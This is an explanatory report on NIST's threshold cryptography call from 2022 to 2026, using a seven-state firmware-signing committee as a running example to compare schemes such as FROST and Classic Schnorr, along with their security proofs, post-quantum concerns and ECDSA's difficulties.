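Brandão and Davidson conclude that deterministic threshold signatures may suit some niche applications, but that random nonces allow simpler and more efficient schemes. In an informal comparison, they rate threshold signing as safer than ordinary signing against side-channel attacks, however the parties generate the nonce, as long as the number of corrupt parties stays within the scheme's limit. They stress that the comparison is only for intuition.

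The notes' main proposal is a public call for threshold schemes that work with the EdDSA verifier. Submitters would supply code, explanations and security analysis, and would have to prove at least strong unforgeability against active attackers. Strong unforgeability means that an attacker cannot produce any new signature, even on a message already signed. The toy signature (4, 0) shows how a careless verifier can break this property. Since the powers of 2 repeat after eleven steps, (4, 11) satisfies the same equation, so the verifier has to reject any second number above 10. For firmware, this kind of forgery matters less than ordinary forgery, because a second signature on an approved update does not get new code onto the chip.

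The notes also list work still to do, including a practical scheme with a strong proof of security against adaptive attackers and a way to prove to outsiders that several parties took part. They say that a quantum computer could plausibly break EdDSA and that NIST may one day retire it, but that experience with it may help with dividing post-quantum keys.

NIST has never finalized Brandão and Davidson's notes, so a state that cites them is citing a draft of a research report. NIST took comments on the draft until 24 October 2022. In a January 2025 planning note on the draft's web page, NIST said it was still developing the draft, and at the end of May 2026 the page still listed only the 2022 version.

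### The first draft of the call

Three weeks after the notes came out, a post on *MPTC-forum*, the project's public mailing list, announced a call for threshold schemes, expected in 2023. The first draft appeared on 25 January 2023 and covered much more than EdDSA. Brandão and Peralta divided it into two categories. Category 1 was for threshold versions of operations that NIST already specifies: signing with EdDSA, ECDSA or RSA, RSA encryption, two-party key agreement, symmetric operations such as AES, and key generation. Category 2 was for operations that NIST does not specify but that might be easier to divide or have other useful features.

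The draft was for comment. In its preface, Brandão and Peralta asked readers not to submit any scheme yet, but they encouraged teams to start preparing, with the draft as a baseline.

The draft's technical requirements covered the same six subjects on which NIST had sought comments in 2021, from the scope of proposals to building blocks. Its threshold profiles sorted schemes by the number of parties and the share an attacker may corrupt. Seven states fall in the "small" group of four to eight parties. They can assume an honest majority if they use a 4-of-7 scheme that resists forgery by only three corrupt states. A 5-of-7 scheme that resists forgery by four has to work with a dishonest majority, so it cannot use techniques that rely on an honest one, such as the joint hash computation by Bonte and colleagues.

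### Comments and the 2023 workshop

NIST took comments on the first draft until 10 April 2023. In the forum post *Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, it suggested commenting on uses for particular schemes, and on whether schemes that are easy to divide could also be quantum-resistant or have other advanced features. In the second draft, Brandão and Peralta thank 32 people for comments on the first. They also had feedback from an online NIST workshop held from 26 to 28 September 2023.

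In October 2023, Matthias Geihs asked NIST on the public forum to consider explicitly including threshold key derivation, in which the parties compute new keys from existing secrets, in Category 1. The first draft had mentioned key derivation in that category only as support for key exchange between two parties. The second draft's table of NIST-specified operations does not list key derivation separately, but it adds hash functions and message authentication codes, which are usually used to build it.

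### What changed in the second draft

In the second draft, dated 27 March 2025, NIST again told readers not to submit. Brandão and Peralta describe the changes as substantial, but teams would have to supply largely the same material as before.

| | January 2023 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations NIST specifies | Category 1, with five subcategories | Class N, with four categories |
| Other operations | Category 2, with eight subcategories | Class S, with seven categories |
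| NIST signatures to divide | EdDSA, ECDSA, RSA | The same three, plus ML-DSA and hash-based signatures |
| Main parts of a package | Five | Three |
| Stated goals | Three | Four |

Part of this is reorganization. Key agreement was grouped with key generation, and the instructions for running the code became part of the software component. In Class S, fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computing on encrypted data, got its own category. In 2023 it had shared a category with encryption schemes tied to a person's identity or attributes.

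The most important change for firmware is the addition of two post-quantum signature schemes, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, to the NIST-specified class. ML-DSA's security rests on problems about mathematical lattices, while SLH-DSA relies only on a hash function. The Secretary of Commerce approved both as standards in August 2024. In January 2023 neither standard was finished, and the first draft listed only NIST signatures that a large quantum computer could break. The new fourth goal is to examine how ready post-quantum cryptography and other advanced features are for threshold use.

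Brandão and Peralta also warned submitters that NIST plans to disallow its quantum-vulnerable signatures by 2035, and that it will eventually stop recommending threshold versions of them on their own. Combining a quantum-vulnerable scheme with a post-quantum one could remain acceptable if the combination stays secure as long as either part does. A chip still in service in 2035 that can check only EdDSA signatures would then depend on a signature scheme that NIST no longer allows, regardless of how many states had jointly signed its firmware.

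Brandão and Peralta treat the quantum resistance of the signature separately from that of the threshold protocol for dividing its key, and they invite different combinations of the two. A group that moved to a post-quantum signature would still have to check whether a quantum computer could break the protocol its members use to sign.

The draft's stated purpose also shifted slightly. The 2023 abstract invites submissions to help NIST develop "future recommendations and guidelines". In the 2025 abstract, the aim is to gather public reference material to support a report that will describe the schemes and may recommend further steps. Both drafts include future recommendations among their goals, so this is at most a change of emphasis, but a state hoping for a standard would have found less encouragement in the newer abstract.

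### The delays

Both the first draft and its web page describe the next version as final, so the second draft appears to have been an extra step. In a 2023 poster, NIST expected submissions in the second half of 2024. By the end of that year, NIST had still not issued a final call, and the project's list of NIST announcements has no entry for the 26 months between the two drafts.

In *NISTIR 8214C 2pd (Second Public Draft) is published*, Brandao (2025) thanked the forum's members for their patience and wrote that the update had taken longer than predicted, but gave no reason. The delay had one benefit, because a call finalized in 2023 would have preceded the post-quantum signature standards, and NIST would have had to amend it or issue another to include them.

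Comments on the second draft were originally due on 30 April 2025, but NIST extended the deadline to 30 May to give teams more time for discussion. On 30 June, Brandao announced that the comments and NIST's clarifications were online. He also gave the dates of the next workshop, 17 to 20 November 2025, but NIST postponed it because of the lapse in US government funding. The final call followed in January 2026, three years after the first draft.

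In the second draft, NIST aimed to receive full packages about eight months after the final call. Eight months from January 2026 would have been September 2026, about two years later than the poster had predicted.

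## January 2026: what the final call asks for

NIST published the final Threshold Call on 20 January 2026. In it, Brandão and Peralta kept the second draft's aim of gathering public reference materials and describing them in a report. The report may recommend processes with a narrower focus, but NIST has not promised to pick a winner or standardize any scheme.

At the January workshop, Brandão (2026), in *MPTS 2026 and the NIST Threshold Call*, described the call as "not a competition for selection of a standard". In contrast, NIST started the post-quantum process that led to ML-DSA and SLH-DSA in order to create new standards. Brandão sees the number of options as one reason for hesitation. Threshold schemes can differ in their models, assumptions and parameters, and it is not clear which choices are useful.

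NIST will post only packages it considers in scope, credible and complete enough for others to study. Outside experts will analyze the packages only after NIST posts them, so a state could not cite the posting as evidence that a scheme is safe.

### Two classes of operation

Class N covers operations that NIST already specifies, and Class S covers special operations that NIST does not specify. Brandão and Peralta divide each class into numbered categories.

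| Type of operation | Class N | Class S | Example of a joint operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing | N1 | S1 | Approving a firmware update |
| Public-key encryption | N2 | S2 | Decrypting a file with a divided key |
| Symmetric operations and hashing | N3 | S3 | Encrypting with AES under a divided key |
| Key generation | N4 | S4 | Creating a key without a dealer |
| Fully homomorphic encryption | – | S5 | Decrypting the result of a computation on encrypted data |
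| Zero-knowledge proofs | – | S6 | Proving that the parties know the private key |
| Gadgets | – | S7 | Refreshing the shares |

In the first four categories of Class S, a team must compare its operation with NIST's and explain how its own is better. The operation might be easier to divide, rely on different assumptions or produce shorter signatures. For new ciphers and hash functions, Brandão and Peralta want joint computation to be at least ten times as efficient as with NIST's designs. The last two categories are for supporting tools, which teams can submit in ordinary single-party form.

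A chip can check a Class N firmware signature with a verifier that NIST has standardized, so only the signing protocol lacks a NIST standard. A Class S signature needs a different verifier, which chipmakers would have to build into the chip's boot code or circuits, and NIST would have approved neither the verifier nor the protocol. But Class S might provide a post-quantum signature that is easier to divide among signers than ML-DSA, or a way to merge signatures from several keys into one.

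Key generation is a separate category because a team can submit a signing scheme that assumes the parties already have correct shares, whether from a dealer or an earlier protocol. States that refuse to use a dealer would need one package that covers both N1 and N4, or two that work together.

### Signatures for the standard verifier

Category N1 has five subcategories.

| Subcategory | Signature scheme | Smallest version in scope | Post-quantum? |
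|---|---|---|---|
| N1.1 | EdDSA | The curve Edwards25519 | No |
| N1.2 | ECDSA | The curve P-256 | No |
| N1.3 | RSA | A 3,072-bit modulus | No |
| N1.4 | ML-DSA | ML-DSA-44 | Yes |
| N1.5 | SLH-DSA, LMS and XMSS | Versions using SHA-256 or SHAKE | Yes |

Brandão and Peralta may add other post-quantum signatures, such as FN-DSA, once NIST has standardized them.

Two requirements apply specifically to N1. The standard verifier must accept the jointly made signature, and the team must explain what kind of unforgeability the scheme provides. The team must also explain whether a corrupted party can influence the signature's value without making the run fail. A party with that influence might be able to leak secrets through the published signature, as in the hidden channel Brandão and Davidson described in their notes on EdDSA.

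The post-quantum schemes add other difficulties. ML-DSA resembles Schnorr's signature, but some of the signatures it could produce would reveal information about the private key, so the signer tests each candidate and starts again if it fails. ML-DSA-44 takes 4.25 attempts on average, and about 7% of signatures need more than ten. A single device can discard failed candidates internally, but a group has to run the test without revealing them to anyone, and each new attempt may require more messages between capitals.

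LMS and XMSS have a different problem. Their private key is a large set of one-time keys, and using one of them twice can let an attacker forge signatures. The parties must therefore agree on which keys they have already used, and a quorum alone does not guarantee that they will. In a 5-of-7 scheme, states 1 to 5 might sign one update and states 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7 the next. If states 1, 2 and 3 are corrupt, they can hide the first signing from states 6 and 7, which may then help sign with the same one-time key again.

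SLH-DSA does not require the signer to keep such a record. But all three schemes rely heavily on hash functions, which are inefficient to compute jointly. Brandão and Peralta do not expect anyone to find an efficient threshold version that works for any quorum and requires each party to store little data. They included the subcategory to explore the limits and encourage better alternatives.

### What a team submits, and when

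Two days after publication, Brandão (2026), in *Threshold Call, Previews, Workshop*, told the project's forum that each team must present its plan at least once before submitting a package. This preview consists of a talk and a writeup, with a main text of at most six pages. The package itself has four parts:

1. The technical specification describes the scheme, analyzes its security and estimates its costs.
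2. The reference implementation is open-source code, with scripts that let other people build and test it.
3. The report on experiments gives measurements and explains them.
4. The notes on patents list any known patents that may cover the scheme and that belong to team members, their employers or their sponsors.

The code has to run on a personal computer with 16 processor cores and 64 gigabytes of memory. Brandão and Peralta recommend running each party as a separate process on that machine and want at least one test with a corrupted party. If the full-strength scheme is too large for the computer, the team must also test a weakened version. For example, if memory use grows with the square of the security level, reducing the level from 128 bits to 16 cuts the memory each party needs by a factor of 64.

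Teams may use generative AI to help write code, but they must review what it produces and understand the technical choices themselves. For at least three years after submission, they are expected to disclose any new vulnerabilities they learn of. Their patent notes do not have to cover patents held by unrelated companies, so a group of states would need to do its own search before using a scheme.

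The call does not require formal verification or validation of the code. Teams must supply test cases with fixed inputs and known outputs, but they decide how thorough the tests are. For a signature with a random nonce, the test must also fix the nonce, because otherwise the output would change every time.

The timetable as first printed was:

| Step | Date | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| First preview | Writeup by 12 January 2026 | No |
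| Second preview | Writeup by 20 April 2026 | No |
| Third preview | Writeup by 22 June 2026 | Only for teams with no earlier preview |
| Preliminary package | 27 July to 7 September 2026 | No |
| Complete package | By 19 October 2026 | Yes |
| Public presentations | 2026 and 2027 | Yes |
| NIST's report | About 2027 | NIST's task |

The first deadline fell eight days before NIST published the call, but 23 teams had submitted previews by 22 January. NIST would check preliminary packages only superficially, for completeness, and send comments after about 30 days. Brandão and Peralta said that the dates could change and that NIST would confirm each deadline on the forum.

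### Three measures of strength

Each submitted scheme needs at least one parameter set that meets the applicable minimums below. Brandão and Peralta also suggest a second, stronger set.

| Measure | Minimum | Suggested second set |
|---|---|---|
| Strength against ordinary computers | About 128 bits | About 192 bits |
| Strength against quantum computers | Category 1 | Category 3 |
| Statistical strength | About 40 bits | 64 bits |

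A strength of 128 bits means that the best known attack takes about 2^128 steps. The figure is approximate, and Brandão and Peralta would accept a scheme that uses standard 128-bit parameters even if the analysis guarantees only 125 bits, or an eighth as many steps.

The quantum minimum applies only to schemes whose teams claim they are post-quantum. NIST sorts these into five categories by comparing them with well-studied algorithms. Breaking a category 1 scheme should take at least as many resources as finding an AES-128 key, and breaking a category 3 scheme should take at least as many as finding an AES-192 key.

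Statistical strength measures the chance that something goes wrong in a single run of the protocol. With 40 bits, the chance is 1 in 2^40, or about one in a trillion. A committee that signs 1,000 updates a year for ten years would face a total risk of about 1 in 110 million. If a corrupted party can make runs fail and the software retries automatically a million times a day, the risk rises to about 1 in 3,000 per year. With 64 bits, the yearly risk at that retry rate would be about 1 in 50 billion, so a group that allows unlimited retries has good reason to choose the stronger set.

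The threshold protocol may be weaker than the operation it divides. For example, a team could divide AES-256, which is considered post-quantum, with a protocol that offers only 128 bits of strength and that a quantum computer could break.

### A committee of seven states

Suppose seven states want their chips to accept an update only if at least five of the states approve it. They also want the key to stay secret and signatures to stay impossible to forge, even if an attacker controls four of the states. This is a 5-of-7 scheme with a corruption threshold of four.

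The committee fits the threshold profile that Brandão and Peralta call "small, dishonest majority", because the attacker may control more than half of its members. The table shows the best each quorum can achieve.

| Quorum | Corrupt states that still cannot forge | Absent states that still cannot stop signing | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-7 | 2 | 4 | Two-thirds honest |
| 4-of-7 | 3 | 3 | Honest |
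| 5-of-7 | 4 | 2 | Dishonest |
| 6-of-7 | 5 | 1 | Dishonest |
| 7-of-7 | 6 | 0 | Dishonest |

The two numbers in each row add up to six, so increasing protection against forgery reduces availability by the same amount. With a quorum of five, three absent signers are enough to stop an update.

A particular scheme may do worse than the table shows, because a protocol can require five parties to sign and still have a security proof that covers only two corrupted ones. Brandão and Peralta require each team to state which threshold applies to each security property and to analyze what happens if an attacker exceeds it. The committee would need a package that proves security with four corrupted parties.

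The size of the group also affects which schemes are practical. Some protocols need more resources as the number of possible quorums grows. Seven states can form 21 groups of five, which is manageable, but a 33-of-64 scheme has about 1.8 × 10^18 possible quorums. Teams choose the profiles for which their schemes are secure and practical, so a scheme that is impractical for a large network could still suit the committee.

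The states might also want a rule that isn't a simple count, such as five approvals that include at least one from each of two rival blocs. Brandão and Peralta accept such rules if the team justifies them and if adding parties to a group that can sign never stops it from signing.

### Attackers inside the committee

Every submitted threshold scheme must come with a proof of security against active corruption. Brandão and Peralta let teams choose between two common ways of defining that security.

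A security proof can use a game in which the attacker controls four of the seven states and can ask the other three to help sign messages of its choice. The attacker wins if it produces a valid signature on a message that none of those three agreed to sign. The proof shows that winning would require breaking an assumption that cryptographers already trust, such as the difficulty of computing private keys from public ones.

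The other way is to imagine a perfectly trustworthy helper who holds the key and signs whenever five states agree. The proof shows that anything the attacker can achieve against the real protocol, it could also achieve against the helper. This can cover more kinds of misbehavior than a single game, but only if the description of the helper includes every property the users need.

Either kind of proof can rely on assumptions about the setup and the network, such as a broadcast channel on which every party receives the same message. Seven governments communicating over the internet would have to build such a channel, and the proof might not hold if a corrupted state could send different messages to different members. The submitted code must include these building blocks, and the specification should discuss what could go wrong on a less reliable network.

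The proof may also assume a static attacker, who picks its targets in advance. For adaptive corruption, where the attacker can pick targets as the protocol runs, Brandão and Peralta strongly prefer a proof but will accept a technical argument. Such proofs are hard to construct, and the techniques they require can slow a protocol without much practical benefit. This requirement is meant to exclude schemes that fail badly against an adaptive attacker, like the 100-party scheme in which five randomly chosen members hold the key.

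For seven states, the difference between a static and an adaptive attacker is small, at least under a game-style definition. If an adaptive attacker can forge a signature by corrupting up to four states along the way, a static attacker could guess at the start which four to corrupt and then make the same moves. There are 35 ways to choose four states out of seven, so the guess is right at least once in 35 attempts on average. This argument loses about 5 of the 128 bits of strength. With 100 parties, 50 of them corrupted, there are about 10^29 choices, and the same argument loses about 96 bits. A missing adaptive proof therefore matters less for a committee of seven than for a large network.

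The last requirement concerns an attacker who moves from one state to another over months or years. The team must discuss how the parties could remove or repair corrupted members and refresh the shares, but does not have to specify or implement any of this. This is the weakest of the requirements for a key that may stay in chips for ten years, because a package could satisfy it and still leave the states to work out how to refresh their shares and who must agree before they do.

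### What security with abort concedes

These requirements protect only what Brandão and Peralta call critical safety properties. Key secrecy is always critical, and so is unforgeability for signatures. A team may treat availability as non-critical and submit a scheme that provides security with abort, in which a corrupted party can make signing fail but cannot learn the key or forge a signature.

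Brandão and Peralta accept this because secrecy and unforgeability are easier to achieve if the protocol does not also have to guarantee a result. For the 5-of-7 committee, no protocol could guarantee a signature when four states are corrupt, because the three honest states are too few to sign.

But security with abort also permits failures that a better protocol could avoid. Suppose two states are corrupt and keep spoiling the signing runs. The five honest states are enough to sign, but they may not know whom to exclude. Only one of the 21 possible groups of five leaves out both culprits, so finding it by trial and error could take 21 runs. With identifiable abort, every failed run exposes at least one culprit, so signing succeeds by the third run. Brandão and Peralta express particular interest in this property but do not require it.

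In many protocols that provide security with abort, a corrupted party can also wait until it has seen the finished signature and then break off the run. The honest states see only a failure, while the attacker holds a valid signature on the update. If the states later find a serious bug in that update and abandon it, the attacker can still install it on any chip that accepts the committee's signatures. The states should therefore assume that a valid signature on an update may exist as soon as they have sent their partial signatures, even if the run fails.

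### The 2035 date

Brandão and Peralta repeat their 2025 warning that NIST plans to disallow its quantum-vulnerable signatures by 2035 and will eventually stop allowing threshold versions of them to be used alone. Their sources for the plan include a draft transition report from November 2024, so the date is not yet firm. States that still relied on EdDSA alone after the ban could no longer claim to follow NIST's recommendations.

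The ban would not necessarily cover a hybrid scheme, in which a chip could require both an EdDSA and an ML-DSA signature on every update. The committee would then have to run two threshold protocols and manage two divided keys.

Brandão and Peralta still invite quantum-vulnerable schemes, because these remain useful while the signatures are in use. These schemes can also serve as a benchmark for how much post-quantum schemes have to improve. The call gives four example combinations, based on whether the threshold protocol is post-quantum and whether the operation it divides is post-quantum.

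| Threshold protocol | Operation | When the combination could make sense |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum-vulnerable | Quantum-vulnerable | While NIST still allows the signature |
| Post-quantum | Post-quantum | When both must withstand a quantum computer |
| Quantum-vulnerable | Post-quantum | When no attacker has a quantum computer while the protocol runs |
| Post-quantum | Quantum-vulnerable | When quantum attackers never see the public key |

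Under the third combination, an attacker could record the messages that the states exchange today and analyze them later with a quantum computer. If the messages revealed the private key, the attacker could forge post-quantum signatures on new updates. The combination may look attractive for firmware, because a signing run is short and the chip has to trust the signature for years. But the states would need to know that the recorded messages could not expose the key, or replace the key in time.

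The fourth combination is of little use for firmware. Every chip needs the public key to check updates, so anyone who buys a chip could probably obtain it. A quantum computer could then compute the private key from the public key, no matter how safely the states generated the keys.

### Comparing the submissions

Teams have so much freedom that their packages may be impossible to compare on equal terms. One team might report the speed of a scheme with three parties in the same room, and another with 50 parties on a slow network. Teams can also use different programming languages and definitions of security.

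Brandão and Peralta chose not to set rigid "apples-to-apples" criteria because possible threshold schemes vary much more than the operations to be divided. A fixed test with, say, three parties would favor schemes designed for three, and NIST would learn little about the rest. They leave narrower comparisons to possible later processes.

The final call sets some limits on scope. Teams must seriously intend their schemes for real use, even if only in a niche, and should not submit a scheme that offers no advantage over an established one. All packages follow the same structure, and all teams measure memory, processing, data sent, number of messages and time.

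This approach makes sense for a first survey, but it is less helpful to a committee that already knows what it needs. No team has to report results for a 5-of-7 scheme with four corrupted parties. The states could produce some of these results themselves, because each package must include scripts and instructions for changing parameters such as the number of parties. A laboratory they all trusted could run every suitable N1 scheme with seven parties on the same computer and simulate the delays between capitals. Comparing the security proofs would be harder, since a scheme may be faster only because its team proved a weaker guarantee.

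## 2026: the sixty previews, and the schemes for elliptic-curve signatures

Teams sent NIST 60 preview writeups in three rounds during 2026. In its list of submissions, NIST (2026) counts 26 from January, 10 from July and 24 that teams presented in talks on 30 September and on 6, 7 and 13 October. The writeups for the last round were due on 7 August, about six weeks later than the call had first announced, and many teams revised theirs afterwards. A preview is only a plan, and a team can still change its members, its techniques or the scope of its proposal until packages are due.

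### What the previews cover

The table shows how many writeups list each type of operation.

| Type of operation | Class N | Class S |
|---|---|---|
| Signing | 24 | 17 |
| Public-key encryption | 2 | 6 |
| Symmetric operations and hashing | 3 | 1 |
| Key generation | 11 | 6 |
| Fully homomorphic encryption | – | 5 |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | – | 5 |
| Gadgets | – | 11 |

The numbers add up to more than 60 because many writeups list several categories. Forty writeups include a signing scheme. Of the 24 in category N1, whose signatures a standard NIST verifier accepts, 18 deal at least partly with elliptic-curve signatures. Of those 18, eight cover Schnorr or EdDSA and 12 cover ECDSA, including two that cover both. The other six N1 writeups are for post-quantum signatures.

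The encryption proposals let a group use a divided key to decrypt a message. The homomorphic-encryption proposals are for computing on data that stays encrypted, such as medical records from several hospitals, and only a quorum can decrypt the result. One of the planned zero-knowledge proofs, from the company Zama, would show that an encrypted input is well formed. Gadgets are components for other schemes. PiVer lets the parties check the shares a dealer gives them, and Dfns-Coord relays messages among them through a coordinator. According to NIST's *TCPT2* (2026), the web page for the July talks, an attacker who fully controls that coordinator can only interrupt the service. Governments that do not trust one another's servers would need a similar coordinator.

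### Who the teams are

The 23 teams of the January round had 185 members in total. Across all three rounds, team sizes range from one person to 31. Many teams include both academics and people from companies. The twelve members of the FROST team come from the universities of Waterloo, Maryland and Washington, from Google and NTT Research, and from several organizations that develop or fund cryptocurrencies. Fireblocks, a New York firm that provides technology to protect digital assets, works with 3MI Labs in Belgium and a consultant at a Paris university.

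Other entrants include researchers at the bank J.P. Morgan and the Estonian company Cybernetica. John Kelsey of NIST presented a scheme for hash-based signatures, so NIST will post and describe work by its own staff, which would be awkward if the call were a competition.

The online January workshop drew more than 600 registrations from over 50 countries, according to NIST's *MPTS 2026* (2026), the event's web page. The live sessions had about 250 logins on the first day and 100 on the fourth. Speakers who presented previews in the first two rounds gave affiliations in twelve countries: the US, Canada, the UK, France, Belgium, Switzerland, Italy, Austria, Denmark, Estonia, Australia and China. Speakers with US affiliations gave 11 of the 25 preview talks in January. One ECDSA scheme, Twig, has authors at Shandong University in China and Virginia Commonwealth University in the US. A committee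 that included both countries might find such a scheme easier to accept, although the researchers' participation isn't evidence of their governments' views.

The digital-asset industry has pushed hardest for a standard. In an August 2025 letter, Berengoltz, Boneh and colleagues (2025) urged NIST to speed up standardization and promised substantial resources to help. A custody firm may hold keys for millions of accounts and sign around the clock, so its engineers care about speed and about preparing signatures in bulk. A firmware committee might have one key per chip family and sign a few times a month, so it would have little use for some of the features these teams advertise.

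### What the patent flags mean

Thirteen writeups are marked "Yes" in NIST's patent column, which means the team reported patents or pending patents whose claims may apply to its scheme. The patent notes in each package will have to give more detail.

The flag does not identify the patent, its owner, the countries where it applies or the price of a license. A pending patent's claims can also change before the patent is granted. An empty cell does not guarantee that no patent applies. The Fireblocks team, for instance, says only that it is not aware of any patents covering its Schnorr scheme.

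Three of the 18 elliptic-curve writeups have the flag: RedETA, KU and Twig. So does TORTL, a proposal for distributed key generation. A patent on a signing protocol would probably affect the states that run the protocol more than the chipmakers, whose chips only run the ordinary verifier. Patents are national, so seven states could each face a different legal position on the same protocol.

### Four ways to make an EdDSA signature jointly

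All the Schnorr proposals use the same basic equation as the toy example. They differ in how they stop a corrupt signer from manipulating the joint nonce and in the assumptions behind their security proofs.

In *Distributed Schnorr Signatures*, Adjedj, Ashur and colleagues (2026) propose the oldest approach, which they call Classic Schnorr. It has three rounds of messages because it includes the extra round from Brandão and Davidson's notes, in which the parties lock in their nonce commitments before revealing them.

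FROST needs only two rounds because its binding nonces make Classic Schnorr's extra round unnecessary. The parties can also do the first round in advance for many signatures at once, which leaves a single round once the message is known (Crites, Gouvea and colleagues, 2026, *FROST*). Gargos has three rounds, like Classic Schnorr (Bacho, Das and colleagues, 2026, *Gargos*). FaFROST, from the July talks, is a two-round variant of FROST.

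| Scheme | Rounds | Main assumption | Attacker covered by the claimed proof | Includes key generation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FROST | 2 | One-more discrete logarithm, plus a newer assumption for most adaptive attacks | Static; adaptive with conditions | No |
| Classic Schnorr | 3 | Ordinary Schnorr signatures are hard to forge | Adaptive | Yes |
| Gargos | 3 | Decisional Diffie–Hellman | Adaptive | No |
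| FaFROST | 2 | One-more discrete logarithm | Adaptive | No |

The assumption behind Classic Schnorr is the easiest to accept, because anyone who uses ordinary Schnorr signatures already makes it. Decisional Diffie–Hellman is also old and widely used. In the notation of the toy example, it is the assumption that someone who sees 2^a and 2^b cannot distinguish 2^(ab) from a random power of 2. The one-more discrete logarithm assumption is stronger than the usual assumption that nobody can compute a private key from a public one. It is the assumption that an attacker who has several public keys, and gets help finding all but one of the private keys, still cannot find the last one.

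Gargos assumes a trusted dealer, and FROST describes key generation only as an ideal process that gives everyone a correct share. A committee without a dealer would have to add a key generation protocol and check that the security proof still holds with it.

### How many states really approved?

The definition of a forgery matters as much as the assumptions. Suppose one state in a 5-of-7 committee is corrupt and also runs the coordinator. Under the weakest definition that Crites and colleagues discuss, a signature counts as forged only if no honest state sent a partial signature on that update. A scheme could meet this definition and still let the corrupt state complete a signature after only one honest state had approved, so two states would have agreed to the update instead of the required five.

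The next definition requires at least as many honest approvals as the quorum minus the number of corrupt parties, here 5 − 1 = 4. This is what a committee means by "five of seven". FROST meets this definition and a stricter one, under which a corrupt coordinator also cannot assemble a signature from approvals that honest parties gave in different signing runs. FROST meets the strictest of the five definitions if the parties authenticate their messages to one another. Crites and colleagues recommend this authentication but leave the method to whoever deploys the scheme.

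These results are for a static attacker. Against an adaptive attacker, FROST is claimed to meet only the weakest definition, and the proof depends on how many parties are corrupt. The one-more assumption is enough if the attacker corrupts at most half as many parties as the quorum, which means at most two states in a 5-of-7 committee.

Protection against four also depends on the assumption that a problem called low-dimensional vector representation is hard. Roughly, each party corresponds to a list of numbers, and the attacker has to match a target by combining the lists of only as many parties as it can corrupt. The proof also uses an idealized model in which the attacker can build new values only by combining the ones it has received.

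### The dispute over adaptive attackers

The vector problem was published in 2025, so other cryptographers have had little time to attack it. In January, Elizabeth Crites, a member of the FROST team, told the workshop that a better proof could not simply remove the assumption. According to the abstract NIST published, no variant of FROST can be proven secure against every adaptive attacker unless its designers modify it or assume that a closely related problem is hard. The same limit applies to a wide range of other schemes whose keys have a common form. Her talk included an attack that would become efficient if someone found a fast way to solve the problem, which nobody is known to have done.

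Other teams have cited this limit as a reason to modify FROST. Paul Gerhart of TU Wien argued in the abstract of his July talk on FaFROST that existing solutions either rely on an extra non-standard assumption, need another round or give up identifiable abort, which he called critical for deployment. FaFROST claims to avoid all three drawbacks. The parties start a separate protocol to identify the culprit only when a run fails, so successful runs have almost no added overhead.

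Bacho, Chen and colleagues (2026) offer another two-round alternative, Mask-FROST, which drops the vector assumption but keeps the idealized model of the attacker. They also show that, without that model, Mask-FROST cannot be proved secure under the one-more assumption alone.

In their preview, Crites and colleagues on the FROST team partly answer the criticism. They state the extra assumption and report that, for some group sizes, the vector problem is hard no matter how much computing power the attacker has. They have not replaced FROST with one of the modified versions.

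The claim for Classic Schnorr is harder to assess. Adjedj and colleagues say that it is secure against adaptive attackers and that the proof's only computational assumption is the security of ordinary Schnorr signatures. Yet Crites's abstract lists another three-round scheme, Lindell's, among those that cannot have such a proof without changes or an extra assumption. Classic Schnorr also gives the parties shares of the key and publishes a public key for each share. It may differ from Lindell's scheme in some way that matters, or its proof may cover fewer cases than the short claim suggests. Reviewers will need the full proof to find out.

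This dispute matters little in practice for seven states, because in such a small group a proof of security against static attackers gives almost as much assurance against adaptive ones. The same is true of FROST's stronger guarantees about the number of approvals.

The recent history of a scheme called Sparkle is a better reason for caution. Its designers published a security proof in 2023. In 2024 another group found a gap in the proof, even for static attackers, and proposed a modified scheme with a new proof. In 2025 Crites and a coauthor showed that the adaptive part of that proof was wrong as well. At the January workshop, Marek Sefranek of TU Wien presented new proofs for the original scheme, using different assumptions. Specialists had written and reviewed all of this work. A state that adopted a threshold scheme as soon as its proof appeared would take a risk that a few years of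 outside scrutiny could reduce.

### What joint EdDSA signing costs

Adjedj and colleagues measured the computation time of Classic Schnorr on a laptop processor, an Intel Core i7-1365U, at 128-bit security.

| Scheme | Key generation, per party | Signing, per party |
|---|---|---|
| 2-of-2 | 430.3 ms | 1.8 ms |
| 3-of-3 | 758.7 ms | 2.0 ms |

These figures leave out networking and are for secp256k1, the curve Bitcoin uses. EdDSA uses a different curve, which the team plans to test, along with groups of up to several dozen parties. FROST's preview has no timings.

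Computation would hardly matter even if a committee of seven took ten times as long. If a message takes 0.2 seconds to travel between capitals, three rounds take 0.6 seconds and two take 0.4, while the officials who review the firmware will need hours or days. The committee therefore has little reason to choose FROST over a three-round scheme for its speed, and can give more weight to the proof, the handling of failed runs and the key generation protocol.

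### Why ECDSA is harder to divide

Some chips can only check ECDSA signatures, and for them the committee would need a different protocol. In Schnorr's scheme, the signer adds the nonce to a multiple of the key. In ECDSA, the signer divides by the nonce. If k is the nonce, x the private key, h the message digest and r a number derived from 2^k, the signature is the pair (r, s), where

s = (h + r × x) / k.

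The toy numbers show what goes wrong. Real ECDSA replaces the powers of 2 with points on a curve and takes r from a point's coordinate. In the toy version, the key is 7, as before, and parties 1 and 3 choose the nonces 4 and 9, which add up to 13, or 2 modulo 11. So r is 2^2 = 4. If the digest is 6, then h + r × x is 6 + 4 × 7 = 34, or 1 modulo 11. Dividing by 2 modulo 11 is the same as multiplying by 6, so s is 6.

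If each party inverted its own nonce, the results, 3 and 5, would add up to 8 instead of 6.

A common solution is to hide the joint nonce behind a random mask:

1. Party 1 picks the random number 3 and party 3 picks 5. Their joint mask is 8, which neither of them knows.
2. Together they compute the nonce times the mask, 2 × 8 = 16, which leaves 5, and publish it. Since the mask is random, the 5 reveals nothing about the nonce.
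3. Anyone can invert 5, which gives 9. Party 1 multiplies its part of the mask by 9 and gets 27, which leaves 5. Party 3 gets 45, which leaves 1.
4. These results add up to 6, the inverse of the nonce. The parties now hold that inverse in shares.

The difficulty is in step 2. The product is (4 + 9) × (3 + 5), which expands to 4 × 3 + 4 × 5 + 9 × 3 + 9 × 5. Party 1 can compute 4 × 3 alone and party 3 can compute 9 × 5 alone, but each of the other two terms combines a secret of party 1 with a secret of party 3. The parties face the same problem when they multiply the inverted nonce by the divided key. With five signers, each of the two multiplications has 20 of these mixed terms.

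### Multiplying secrets

The parties need to turn each mixed product into a sum, with one part for each party. The ECDSA proposals differ mainly in how they do this.

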